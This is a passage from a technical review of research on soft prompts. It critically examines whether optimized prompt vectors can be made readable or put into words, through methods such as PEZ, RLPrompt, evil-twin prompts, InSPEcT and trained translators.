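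The comparison also favours the soft prompt, because the soft prompt was trained to raise the probability of the teacher's own answers, which is nearly the same as reducing the KL divergence from the teacher. The written instructions were not optimised for this. The fairest comparison would be with the best text that a search could find for the same goal.

### Where the prompt takes effect

A prompt can influence an answer by two routes. The answer tokens can attend to the prompt directly, or the question tokens can attend to it, which changes their vectors, and the answer tokens can then use those changed vectors. Zhang and colleagues separated the routes by stopping some of the tokens from attending to the prompt and measuring how much of the prompt's improvement in KL divergence remained.

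When only the answer's tokens could attend to the soft prompt, 80% of the improvement remained. When only the input's tokens could, 33% remained, and when neither could, about 1% remained. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so the two routes overlap. Still, the prompt acts mostly through direct attention while the model writes its answer, and much less by changing how the model represents the question.

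Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the prompt supplies the same thing at every point in the answer. They kept only the direct route and, in the fifth layer, replaced what each answer token drew from the prompt with the average over all answer tokens. The remaining improvement fell from 80% to 28%. So the prompt's contribution has to vary along the answer, which would make sense if the model should question a result just after stating it and not in the middle of a calculation.

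This may be consistent with the nearly constant push that Petrov and colleagues saw in their prefixes. Averaging removes variation in both the strength and the direction of the push, and the strength can vary even with a single prompt vector. The test doesn't show which kind of variation mattered. A prompt of 256 vectors in a 24-layer model also has many more ways to vary its contribution than a short prefix in one layer.

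None of this is necessarily specific to soft prompts. The tokens of an answer can also attend directly to a written instruction and may draw on it more at some points than at others. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the blocking test with an effective written instruction, so we don't know whether the 80% and 33% would differ. They also call the finer comparisons tentative because the figures come from one soft prompt and 60 answers and have no confidence intervals.

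### Describing an effect and reproducing it

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words", but they also write that its main effect is to make the student check its intermediate results. These statements are compatible only if the first means that text cannot reproduce the effect, even though words can describe it.

The coin experiment shows that text can describe a soft prompt without reproducing its effect. "The coin lands heads 20% of the time" fully describes what the soft prompt prepared the network for. But the network's only tokens are heads and tails, and no sequence of six has the same effect as the soft prompt. A plug-in evaluation restricted to six tokens would therefore give a perfect description a poor score. Conversely, spurious prompts raise a model's accuracy even though their text describes nothing about the task.

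If the conclusion is that written instructions cannot reproduce the soft prompt's effect, it goes well beyond the evidence. Three instructions failed on one prompt for one model, and the best one was 17 words long. The researchers didn't try worked solutions in the teacher's style, which would show the student when to stop and check. They also didn't try text from an automatic search, or descriptions written by a language model that had examined the prompt. The model they tested, GPT-OSS, was also the only one of their six whose vectors barely changed direction in training, so the result may not hold for the other five prompts.

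The conclusion doesn't hold for all soft prompts. The four-vector prompt that made Gemma 3 answer concisely has almost the same effect as the text "Be concise", because the researchers started from that text and trained the vectors to imitate it. Whether words can replace a soft prompt therefore depends on what the prompt was trained to do and on what the model can do with an instruction.

The description of the prompt as making the student check its work also needs a better test. The list of tokens shows where the prompt changed the predictions most, but not how much of the 86.8% those changes account for. The rest might come from changes in notation, layout or the choice of method. One test would be to remove the prompt and raise the probabilities of "But" and "Check" directly after each intermediate result by about as much as the prompt did. If that closed most of the gap, the description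 would be largely complete, even though the student can't follow it as an instruction.

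## Can prompts be trained to be readable without losing their effect?

Zhang and colleagues compared their soft prompt with instructions written by people, but several methods can optimize a text for a task automatically.

One approach is to train a soft prompt with an added penalty when its nearest tokens make poor English. Khashabi and colleagues warn that such a joint search for useful and readable prompts has degenerate solutions, because the vectors can do the task while their nearest tokens form fluent text about something else. Most methods therefore require the finished prompt to consist of real tokens, so that the text is exactly what the model receives.

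### PEZ: training vectors but testing tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ. It keeps a set of continuous vectors, which start as the embeddings of real tokens, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the token nearest to each continuous vector.
2. Run the model on some training examples with those tokens as the prompt.
3. Calculate how the loss would change if the tokens' embeddings moved slightly.
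4. Apply that change to the continuous vectors, and leave the tokens' embeddings alone.

If *p*ₜ is a continuous vector at step *t* and η is the size of the training steps, the update is

$$p_{t+1}=p_t-\eta\,\nabla L\big(\text{proj}(p_t)\big)$$

At the end, the program projects the vectors once more and returns the tokens.

The continuous vectors let small updates add up. Suppose one token lies at 0 and another at 1, and each gradient step computed at the first token moves the vector 0.2 toward the second. A method that projects the vector itself onto the nearest token after every step returns it to 0 each time, so it never reaches the second token. With PEZ, the vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the second token becomes the nearest.

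Wen and colleagues used PEZ to train ten-token hard prompts for GPT-2 Large. On the film reviews of SST-2, these prompts reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a soft prompt and 80.8% for a short fixed template alone. On the news stories of AG News, the figures were 77.1%, 92.8% and 58.3%. On each task, the hard prompts kept a little over half of the soft prompt's gain over the template.

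Wen and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes improbable text. The penalty had a weight of only 0.003, against 0.997 for the task, and changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. It did little for readability. One SST-2 prompt trained with it included "negative", "immature" and "energetic screenplay", but also "Mandarin" and the fragment "ollywood", which appeared twice. They say that none of the methods they compared produced coherent English, although some three-token prompts for AG News, such as "Brian blog", were easier to understand.

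The relevant words are still informative. These prompts started from the task's answer words, but every token changed during training, so "negative" was not left over from the start.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for readability

A program can't ask a person to judge every prompt it tries, so researchers usually measure readability by perplexity. They give the prompt to a language model and calculate how well the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

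$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for a random string of tokens.

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for hard prompts. It generates each prompt one token at a time, using a frozen language model of 82 million parameters with a small trainable layer inside it. It then tests the prompt on the task and uses the result as a reward for training that layer. The method needs no gradients from the model that does the task.

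One test used RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, and only 16 training examples for each possible answer. Prompts of five real tokens reached 92.5% accuracy on SST-2, while prompts of five soft vectors averaged 73.8% and varied widely between runs. On AG News the soft prompts were slightly ahead, at 82.6% to 80.2%. Real tokens are therefore not always a disadvantage, at least when there is too little data to train a soft prompt reliably.

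Making the tokens readable reduced performance more. Deng and colleagues trained prompts that make GPT-2 XL rewrite a negative review as a positive one, or the reverse. The prompts had an average perplexity of about 254,000, higher than the roughly 50,000 that would result if GPT-2 gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. When the researchers restricted each choice to the 20 most likely next tokens according to GPT-2, perplexity fell to 82, but the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

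One of the restricted prompts was "I love my life (", which is readable but isn't an instruction to rewrite a review. The restriction can't fully explain the low score, because three human-written templates averaged 64.2. The search missed readable prompts that scored higher, although the templates may have been longer than five tokens.

Some of the learned words make sense once we know where they go in the input. For SST-2, the model reads the review and the prompt, then fills a blank with "great" or "terrible". With "It was" before the blank, RoBERTa-large got 82.8% right. With the single word "Absolutely", which Deng and colleagues picked out from their learned prompts, it got 91.7%. "Absolutely" probably helps because a strong adjective often follows it. The prompt is readable and its effect is understandable, but it doesn't describe the task.

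### Adding readability to the goal

Patel and colleagues set out two criteria for an interpretable prompt. The first is that the nearest-token text is faithful to the vectors. Besides the difference in task performance, they propose measuring how far the vectors are from their nearest tokens and how much the model's outputs differ when it is given the text instead of the vectors. The second is scrutability, meaning that a person can understand the text, which they measure by its perplexity under GPT-2 XL.

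A hard prompt gets a perfect score on all three measures of faithfulness because the text is the prompt. Patel and colleagues chose hard prompts, so the only difficulty left is scrutability. As with the spurious prompts, a person may be unable to tell from the text what it makes the model do.

Patel and colleagues first tested PEZ on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, using T5-small, a model of about 60 million parameters. The best soft prompts reached 62%, while PEZ stayed at 38%, the same as no prompt. They concluded that PEZ had failed to converge, and never added the perplexity penalty to it.

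The two scores suggest a simpler explanation. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model scores about 62% by always answering "yes" and about 38% by always answering "no". The soft prompt may have only made T5-small answer "yes" every time. In that case, the experiment shows that PEZ failed to find even a very simple prompt for this model, but not how much performance is lost by making a prompt readable.

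The second experiment added a perplexity penalty to RLPrompt. The task was SST-2 again, and the model was DistilGPT2, with 82 million parameters.

| Length | What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | Accuracy only | 0.81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 tokens | Accuracy, with a small perplexity penalty | 0.71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
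| 5 tokens | Low perplexity only | 0.50 | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 tokens | Accuracy only | 0.78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 tokens | Accuracy, with a small perplexity penalty | 0.69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager … |
| 15 tokens | Low perplexity only | 0.50 | Options Info Info Info … |

The penalty made common English words more frequent, but the prompts still had little to do with film reviews, and many of their words came from computing. The prompts also changed from one stage of training to the next.

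The longer prompts show why perplexity is a poor measure of readability. After "Info Info Info", another "Info" is very easy to predict, so a search for low perplexity can produce a prompt that repeats the same word. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be flawed.

The five-token prompts are somewhat related to the task, though. Both prompts that beat chance end in "profoundly" or "absolutely", words that Deng and colleagues found useful for judging reviews. The prompt that scored 0.50 has no such word. The final adverb may cause most of the effect, and running the model with the adverb alone would easily test this.

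### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Patel and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate "a fundamental trade-off" between interpretability and performance. In one sense there has to be a trade-off, because readable prompts are a subset of all prompts, so the best readable prompt can't achieve a lower training loss than the best prompt overall. But the difference could be tiny, and we can't tell from these experiments how large it has to be.

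Only one setting in the SST-2 results optimizes for both readability and accuracy. The fall to 0.50 came from a search that ignored accuracy, so it isn't evidence of a trade-off. The drop from 0.81 to 0.71 is more relevant, but it reflects only one search algorithm and one imperfect definition of readability. Patel and colleagues also report much lower perplexity on rewriting reviews, with a loss of only about 10% in the content score. Individual words in those prompts became easier to understand, but the prompts as a whole did not.

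Model size matters even more. A readable instruction can only work if the model can follow it, and DistilGPT2 and T5-small are far smaller than the models people now instruct in plain language. Deng and colleagues found signs of this in the GPT-2 family. In the two smallest models, templates written by people did worse at rewriting reviews than prompts trained on any of the models. In GPT-2 Large and XL, the templates generally did better than prompts trained on other models, although in XL they still did worse than a prompt trained on XL itself. Making prompts readable may therefore reduce performance less as models get better at following instructions, but we would need the same experiment on a modern model to know.

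### Unreadable prompts made of real words

A hard prompt can be just as hard to read as a soft one, even though its vectors are exactly the embeddings of tokens. The position of a soft prompt's vectors, which lie between words or far from them, may therefore not fully explain why it is illegible.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) showed this with prompts whose meaning they already knew. They gave an ordinary instruction to Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and collected 100 of its answers. They then searched for another prompt that would make those answers as likely as possible. The search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries some of them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

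For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that includes "Produ", "bundcules" and "cation of stars efect", with a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the answers and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. Its suggestion, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3.

These figures cover whole answers, so they are much larger than the per-token figures for Zhang and colleagues' prompt. At a divergence of 4.4, a typical answer is about 80 times less likely than under the original prompt, and at 16.3 it is about 12 million times less likely. Small differences in wording add up over a long answer, so even a good paraphrase scores badly. The measure tests whether two prompts lead to the same text, which is stricter than testing whether they mean the same thing.

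Across 100 instructions, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion ended closer to the original than the suggestion itself 92% of the time. Penalizing unlikely text made the results more fluent, but the penalized prompts were further from the original than the unpenalized ones in 70% of comparisons. They were still closer than GPT-4's suggestions 81% of the time. Removing about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in English text, nearly half the vocabulary, eliminated some of the odd characters without significantly changing how well the prompts matched the original.

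In this experiment, a readable prompt with the full effect always existed, because the original instruction has zero divergence from itself. The search was minimizing that divergence but still ended in gibberish. An unreadable result therefore doesn't rule out a readable prompt with the same effect.

Optimized prompts can make no sense even when every word is legible. For *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words. The optimized counterpart of a sentence about Tom playing in the grass began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". They also found that a simple classifier could distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones by the model's internal activity, even though the two had similar effects on its output, which suggests that the model reaches similar answers from somewhat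 different internal states.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation exactly. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, without changing the output. So some of the apparent nonsense was probably there only because the search had to fill ten places. Of the remaining tokens, some could be replaced by many unrelated ones, while others had only a few working substitutes, often with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

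By contrast, almost any replacement for the last token changed the continuation, and the original token usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the output. This is consistent with the adverbs at the end of Patel and colleagues' prompts.

The four researchers also marked the tokens they thought mattered, after seeing both the prompt and its output. Marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for unmarked tokens. So people can partly read these prompts in hindsight, but that is much easier than predicting what an unfamiliar prompt will do.

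In the earlier experiment, Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a token with a marker for unknown text usually disrupted a twin more than it disrupted a natural prompt, which suggests that few of the twin's tokens have no effect. The two results are compatible if the marker itself is disruptive, because Rakotonirina and colleagues instead deleted tokens or tried thousands of different replacements.

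### Why searches end in gibberish

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute the problem to what the search is asked to find. Most searches look for the question *q* that makes an answer *a* most likely, and nothing in that goal favours English. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10 to the power 51 strings of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Even if a nonsense string is very unlikely to work, some will beat the best sentence. The paper's solution is to search for the question that is most probable given the answer. By Bayes' rule,

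$$P(q\mid a)\propto P(a\mid q)\,P(q)$$

The usual search leaves out the second factor, the probability of the question as text. The researchers estimate this probability with a language model, so it is closely related to perplexity.

They also changed the search, starting from a draft question supplied by a model trained to write backwards, from answer to question. The program then randomly replaces, inserts or deletes tokens, and accepts or rejects each edit by a rule that favours probable questions but doesn't always choose the most probable one.

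They tested this on 371 trivia answers with Llama-3.2-1B, measuring answer likelihood, question fluency and the choices of a language model judge. The answers were slightly less likely than with the original questions, but the new questions were more fluent than those from any competing method, including PEZ. The judge picked the new question as the most plausible match for the answer in 329 cases, and those from the three competing methods in 23, 13 and 6.

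The other methods in that comparison had started from random tokens. When the researchers started them from the same first drafts as the new method, all three produced more fluent prompts, and one that also took the probability of the question into account came fairly close to the new method. Part of the new method's advantage therefore comes from its better starting point.

The new questions are readable, but their meaning often differs from that of the originals. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was about Wimbledon titles, and the method produced one about an award for the best men's player in 2018. If the same thing happened with a task prompt, the resulting text would be fluent but describe the wrong instruction.

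A task prompt also has to work on many examples, and Bayes' rule multiplies one likelihood per example by a single probability for the prompt's text. With thousands of examples, a tiny improvement on each could outweigh a large loss of fluency, so the method may not keep task prompts readable unless it gives the text's probability extra weight.

### Other ways to lose less

Gibberish can also come from a flaw in the search. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae et al., 2024) identifies one in RLPrompt, whose network has to estimate the value of every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter vector. In the paper's own setup, that means 50,272 estimates from 768 numbers, which can't all be accurate. Training concentrates on likely tokens, so the worst errors fall on unlikely ones, and the search keeps choosing tokens whose value the network has overestimated.

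Choi and colleagues' method, PIN, considers only the 10,000 tokens that a language model rates most likely at each position, and gives most of those no chance of selection. They report that its prompts were more natural and produced better results than those from the earlier methods in tests on classification, rewriting text and describing images. If readability and performance can improve together, the earlier prompts were not the best possible.

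Another option is to search only among texts that a language model writes. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a shift from training embeddings to this approach. A model proposes prompts and a program keeps those that do well on the task, so the prompts are readable from the start, and success is usually measured by task performance. In one popular version, a model criticizes a prompt in words, and the criticism is used as a "textual gradient" to improve it. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), Melcer, Chen and colleagues found that textual gradient methods often improve performance, but not in the way the comparison with gradients implies.

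Some work uses "interpretable" in a sense that doesn't involve words. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) adds a training loss based on the geometric structure of the prompt's vectors and reports faster training and higher accuracy. This approach may help explain why some soft prompts train better than others, but it doesn't produce readable text.

Kongsomjit and colleagues avoid the trade-off between readability and performance during training by optimizing the soft prompt for performance alone. They then use a second model to translate it into text.

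## Can a language model put a soft prompt into words?

Several methods use a language model to describe a soft prompt in ordinary language, and such a description is called a verbalization. Unlike nearest-token projection, a verbalization can draw on all the prompt's vectors together and be as long as necessary. But language models write fluent, plausible descriptions even when they have gotten no information from the vectors.

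### Copying hidden states into a second prompt

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) introduced InSPEcT, a version of Patchscopes. Patchscopes is a general technique for decoding a model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. It takes a hidden state from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, where the surrounding text is designed to elicit a description of what the state contains.

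InSPEcT has four steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt alone and record the hidden state of each vector at some layer ℓ.
2. Write a second text, the target prompt. It lists a few other tasks with their labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and ends with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each vector of the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on the target prompt, but replace the placeholders' hidden states at some layer ℓ* with the recorded ones.
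4. Let the model continue writing.

If *h*ᵢ is the hidden state of the *i*-th soft vector and *x*ᵢ is that of the *i*-th placeholder, the replacement is

$$x_i^{(\ell^{*})}\leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad i=1,\dots,L$$

The model stays unchanged. If it processes the copied states as another task description, it should continue the list's format and write out the task and its labels. Attention may also have combined the vectors by layer ℓ, so the method can recover meaning that no single vector holds.

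Ramati and colleagues tried this on the five classification tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors, saved copies at intervals during training, and read each copy with three target prompts. They used Llama models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They reported results for SST-2, SST-5, AG News and Subj, but left out TREC because its soft prompts had low accuracy and poor descriptions.

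Each description received two scores. The class rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the description shares with a correct one, after removing common words such as "the". The best descriptions named every label and had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9. One prompt for SST-2 gave "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", and one for AG News gave "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". Other descriptions were less tidy, such as "Sports? Technology? Business? World?"

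Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate, and longer prompts gave better descriptions than shorter ones. The link with accuracy is evidence that the descriptions drew on the soft prompts. The target prompts stayed the same throughout training, so guesses at another typical task for the list would have been as good at the start as at the end.

The researchers also replaced the list of tasks with an empty target prompt and with a nonsensical one. The model still named relevant labels, although the format of its answers varied too much for automatic scoring. The correct labels therefore did not come from the list of tasks.

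The example tasks in the target prompts do seem to be the source of some wrong readings. For SST-5, Ramati and colleagues print the reading "is a genre of literature that explores the impact of science and technology". This fluent definition of science fiction has nothing to do with grading film reviews, but one of their example tasks was to sort passages into genres including science fiction. When Kongsomjit and colleagues later applied InSPEcT to a soft prompt for sorting sentences about musical instruments, the model wrote about identifying an author as "Shakespeare or Marlowe", names that also come from the method's example tasks.

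### Choosing the layers

InSPEcT needs a layer to copy from and a layer to copy into. Kongsomjit and colleagues count 1,024 possible pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and report that most produce nonsense, so they had to search all of them for a good one. This took about 25 minutes per task on a powerful graphics processor.

In these experiments, the search identifies a good description by comparing it with the known answer. This makes chance matches likely. If only one reading in 200 contained both "positive" and "negative" by chance, 1,024 readings would include about five, and the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%. Someone with an unknown soft prompt would have no answer to compare with, so they couldn't do this search and would need a pair of layers that had already worked on other prompts.

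### Do missing labels mean anything?

In the first version of their paper, Ramati and colleagues used the descriptions of their SST-5 soft prompts to explain why the prompts reached only 50% to 60% accuracy. The task has five grades, from "terrible" to "great", but the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". They suggested that the prompts might not have captured the full range of grades.

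Their own results count against the simplest form of this explanation. Prompts whose descriptions listed only three grades did confuse "great" with "good" and "terrible" with "bad", but they still gave the correct label to about two fifths or more of the reviews in each of the two extreme classes. The model could hardly have done that if the soft prompts had left those grades out, so the descriptions were missing something that the vectors supplied.

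A description may still be more likely to omit a label when the prompt performs poorly on that label. To test this, we would need the same figures for prompts whose descriptions listed all five grades.

### Looking for shortcuts

Anyone can find a task's labels by running the soft prompt on a few examples and reading the answers, so naming them is only a modest achievement. Learning how the prompt makes the model decide would be more useful. Ramati and colleagues tried to do this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither.

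SNLI is known to contain words that occur much more often with one answer than with the others, so a model can do fairly well by noticing them and ignoring the logic. The researchers trained ten prompts of 14 vectors over eight passes through the data. They then changed the target prompt to ask which features were used to classify each label, and counted three groups of words in the replies: the five words most misleadingly associated with each answer, the ten most common words in the replies, and ten words picked from them at random.

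Compared with the replies for untrained prompts, the replies for trained prompts contained the misleading words more often from early in training, and the other two groups of words slightly less often.

The researchers then checked whether these words were associated with biased predictions. Suppose "outside" is associated with the answer entailment. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" are truly entailment and the model predicts entailment for 70% of them, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias towards a misleading word's associated answer was generally positive when the word appeared in the reply and centred on zero when it didn't. In a statistical test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was about 3 in 100 billion.

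This is the best evidence so far that a verbalization can reveal something about how a soft prompt works, but that probability likely overstates the strength of the evidence. The comparison pools many words and many saved copies of only ten soft prompts. Copies of the same prompt saved at successive stages of training resemble each other, so they are not independent observations.

Training time could also explain the link. If the misleading words become more frequent during training and the predictions also become more biased, the two will be correlated even if the reply carries no information about that particular prompt's bias. Comparing different prompts at the same stage of training would avoid this problem.

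A third possibility is that the words reflect the subject of the data. SNLI's sentences come from descriptions of photographs, so a prompt trained on them could easily bring up "outside" even if it hadn't learned a shortcut. The comparison groups don't rule this out, because both came from the model's replies. A better comparison group would be words that are just as common in SNLI but have no link to any answer.

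### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to turn soft prompts into text. This requires many soft prompts paired with correct descriptions, which nobody has because finding those descriptions is the goal of the research. They instead paired each prompt with a description of the task it was trained on. They reason that a true description of the task should also be true of the information in the prompt's vectors, even if it isn't complete.

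The researchers built two collections. For the first, a language model generated 5,500 sets of five related labels, such as "music, films, books, art, software", and wrote 100 sentences for each label. For each set, the researchers trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors to sort the sentences by label. These prompts averaged 73.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The target text for each prompt was its list of five labels.

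The second collection came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large set of language tasks with written instructions. Filtering left 539 tasks for training the translator and 96 for testing it. Each soft prompt was trained on 450 examples of its task, and the translator was trained to turn the soft prompt into the task's written instruction.

The translator is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that the soft prompts were trained for. It receives the 20 vectors as input and learns through LoRA to write the matching text. Starting from the same model makes sense because it already responds correctly to the vectors. Each collection has its own translator.

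On label sets it wasn't trained on, the first translator named 80% of the correct labels. Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong labels, was 0.68. InSPEcT scored zero on both measures. For a prompt about "drum, piano, violin, flute, guitar", the first translator wrote "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo".

That zero understates how well InSPEcT can work. Searching the pairs of layers separately for every prompt would have taken about 95 days, so the researchers chose one pair using 50 of the training sets and applied it to every prompt. On the standard classification tasks, where they could search all the pairs, the difference was much smaller.

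| Task | Labels named by InSPEcT | Labels named by the translator | F1, InSPEcT | F1, translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SST-5 | 60% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Subj | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| AG News | 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| TREC | 16% | 83% | 0.18 | 0.62 |

For SST-5, for example, the translator listed all five grades but added "wonderful", "excellent", "awful" and "love", so five of its nine different words were right. For AG News, it listed the four topics and then added "contracts", "agreements", "deals" and "real, estate". A reader who didn't already know the labels couldn't tell which words were labels.

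Unlike Ramati and colleagues, Kongsomjit and colleagues found that a soft prompt could be readable without being accurate. One prompt for sorting sentences under "pity, empathy, compassion, mercy, sorrow" led to the correct label only 41% of the time, yet the translator's output included all five labels. A prompt for "gps, lidar, braille, sonar, radar" was 93% accurate but had a poorer reading, which included "google" and "echolocation".

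They suggest that the first kind of prompt may contain correct instructions that the model is too small to carry out. A simpler explanation is that training rewards a soft prompt for making the permitted answers likely, which the prompt can do before it has learned which answer goes with which sentence. The translator would then be reading a list of permitted answers. Lester and colleagues found answer words near their T5 vectors, which fits this explanation.

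### Reading instructions as well as labels

The second translator's task is harder, because an instruction contains more than a list of labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues measured how similar its texts were in meaning to the true instructions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Its texts averaged 0.427, compared with 0.269 for InSPEcT.

Some of the translations are close. In one task, the model must decide whether a sentence from a conversation with a virtual assistant is a question. The translator produced an instruction to answer "yes" if the query is a question and "no" if it is a statement. It couldn't have gotten this from the labels alone, since thousands of tasks have "yes" and "no" as their answers.

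Other translations are fluent but wrong. In one task, the model receives two sentences joined by "because" and has to decide whether the second could have caused the first. The translation describes the task as deciding whether "the explanation for the given plot hole or inconsistency is plausible". It has the right labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", and the idea of an explanation, but the task doesn't involve a plot hole. A reader couldn't tell from the wording which part is wrong. InSPEcT's failures are easier to spot. For the same prompt, it produced a repeated instruction to generate a noun from the first letter of the input.

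The effect of training data also makes the average similarity hard to interpret. The average was already 0.383 with about 65 training tasks (12% of the total), and it rose to 0.427 with all 539. Kongsomjit and colleagues compare this to the Rosetta Stone, where a few thousand words were enough to connect two languages. The model may already be able to read its own soft prompts and need only a few examples to connect them with English.

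Another possibility is that the translator quickly learned what instructions in this collection look like. They share much of their wording, such as "In this task, you are given", and many call for one of two labels, so a text in the right style would somewhat resemble almost any of them. Comparing each translation with the instructions for the other 95 test tasks would show how much of the 0.427 comes from style.

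### How well do the translations work as prompts?

Kongsomjit and colleagues also ran a plug-in evaluation, giving the translations to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as ordinary text in place of the soft prompts. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the extent to which two texts share words in the same order. The soft prompts averaged about 0.72 and the translations 0.22.

The ratio of these scores is a little under a third, so the paper's 32% appears to be a share of the raw score, without subtracting what the model scores with no prompt. If the model scored 0.10 with no prompt, for example, the translations would keep about 19% of the soft prompts' gain.

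Using the task data to select translations raised the score from 0.18 to 0.22. For each soft prompt, the researchers generated several translations, tried them on the examples used to train the prompt, and kept the best. The selected text is a good prompt, but it is not purely a reading of the vectors, because the examples helped to choose it.

The translation causes little of the remaining loss. When the researchers gave the model the true task descriptions, it scored only 0.236, and paraphrases of those descriptions scored 0.269, so even a perfect translation would have left nearly all of the gap between 0.22 and 0.72. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for the true descriptions seem to come from the training tasks and the 0.22 comes from the test tasks, but 0.22 and 0.236 are close to each other and both far below 0.72.

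One likely reason is the format of the answers. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes" and the model replies "The answer is yes". The reply is right, but its ROUGE-L score is only 0.4, ignoring case, because just one of its four words matches. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples makes the model produce the bare label every time. With a written description, the model may answer in a sentence or add a long explanation.

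So 32% is a poor measure of how accurately the translator describes soft prompts. It combines the translator's errors with whatever a correct description fails to make the model do. The same problem affected the written instructions that Zhang and colleagues compared with their mathematics prompt. The translations score about 93% as high as the true descriptions with selection and 76% as high without it.

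Those higher percentages overstate how well the translator does, though. Even a correct description scores only 0.236, so a description with the right labels and the wrong task might not score much lower. To use this test, we would need to know whether a description of some other task scores well below 0.18.

### Giving the translations to a second model

Another version of the paper describes a test in which a larger model received the translations. On average, the larger model did better with a translation than without one, and better than the small model did with the original soft prompt.

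The comparison with no prompt is the most informative. The larger model never received the vectors and is unlikely to share the original, smaller model's odd reactions to particular strings of words. If the text helps the larger model, it probably contains some accurate information about the task. Helping the original model is easier, because that model can respond well even to prompts that describe nothing, such as the spurious prompts.

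The comparison with the soft prompts is less meaningful. On the task of recognizing questions, the soft prompt scored 0.01 on the small model, while the translation scored 0.80 on the larger one. A score of 0.01 suggests that the small model's answers were almost never in a usable form. It is also hard to reconcile with the average of 0.72 that the researchers report elsewhere for their soft prompts.

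Showing the larger model a few worked examples is a more direct way to get it to do the task, and this beat the translation on most of the 96 tasks. The translation did better on 10, many of them obscure tasks where a few examples fit several different rules. A soft prompt has an advantage on such tasks because training can use hundreds of examples.

### Describing images under a soft prompt's influence

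*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the paper on finding objects in specialized images, has the clearest control. When the researchers asked the model what its soft prompt meant, it tended to treat the vectors as the nearest ordinary token, usually the blank space the vectors were initialized from. Asking with an image present didn't work either, because the soft prompt made the model start listing objects and their positions.

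Their solution, SOFT2HARD, is less direct. With the soft prompt in place, they ask the model to describe the objects it is looking for in each training image. The model then condenses these descriptions into one general instruction, which the researchers test as plain text, without the soft prompt. The instruction therefore describes the images as the model processes them under the soft prompt's influence, and it can reflect an effect of the vectors only if that effect changes the model's descriptions.

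The researchers then repeated the whole procedure without the soft prompt. The results are average detection scores over 20 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Names and handwritten instructions | 11.3 |
| Instruction from SOFT2HARD, without using the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction from SOFT2HARD, using the soft prompt | 12.5 |
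| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

The instruction raises the score by 1.7 points, about 44% of the soft prompt's gain of 3.9, and ties with the best specialized method for searching for text prompts. But 1.4 of those 1.7 points come from asking a capable model to look at the training images and summarize them. The soft prompt adds the other 0.3, about 8% of its own gain. Without the control, the full 1.7 points would look like evidence of a successful verbalization.

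Even the 0.3-point average gain is doubtful. Using the soft prompt made the instruction better on ten datasets, by an average of 1.9 points, and worse on the other ten, by an average of 1.4. We would expect an even split if the soft prompt made no systematic difference. Retraining a soft prompt from another random start often changes a dataset's score by more than these averages.

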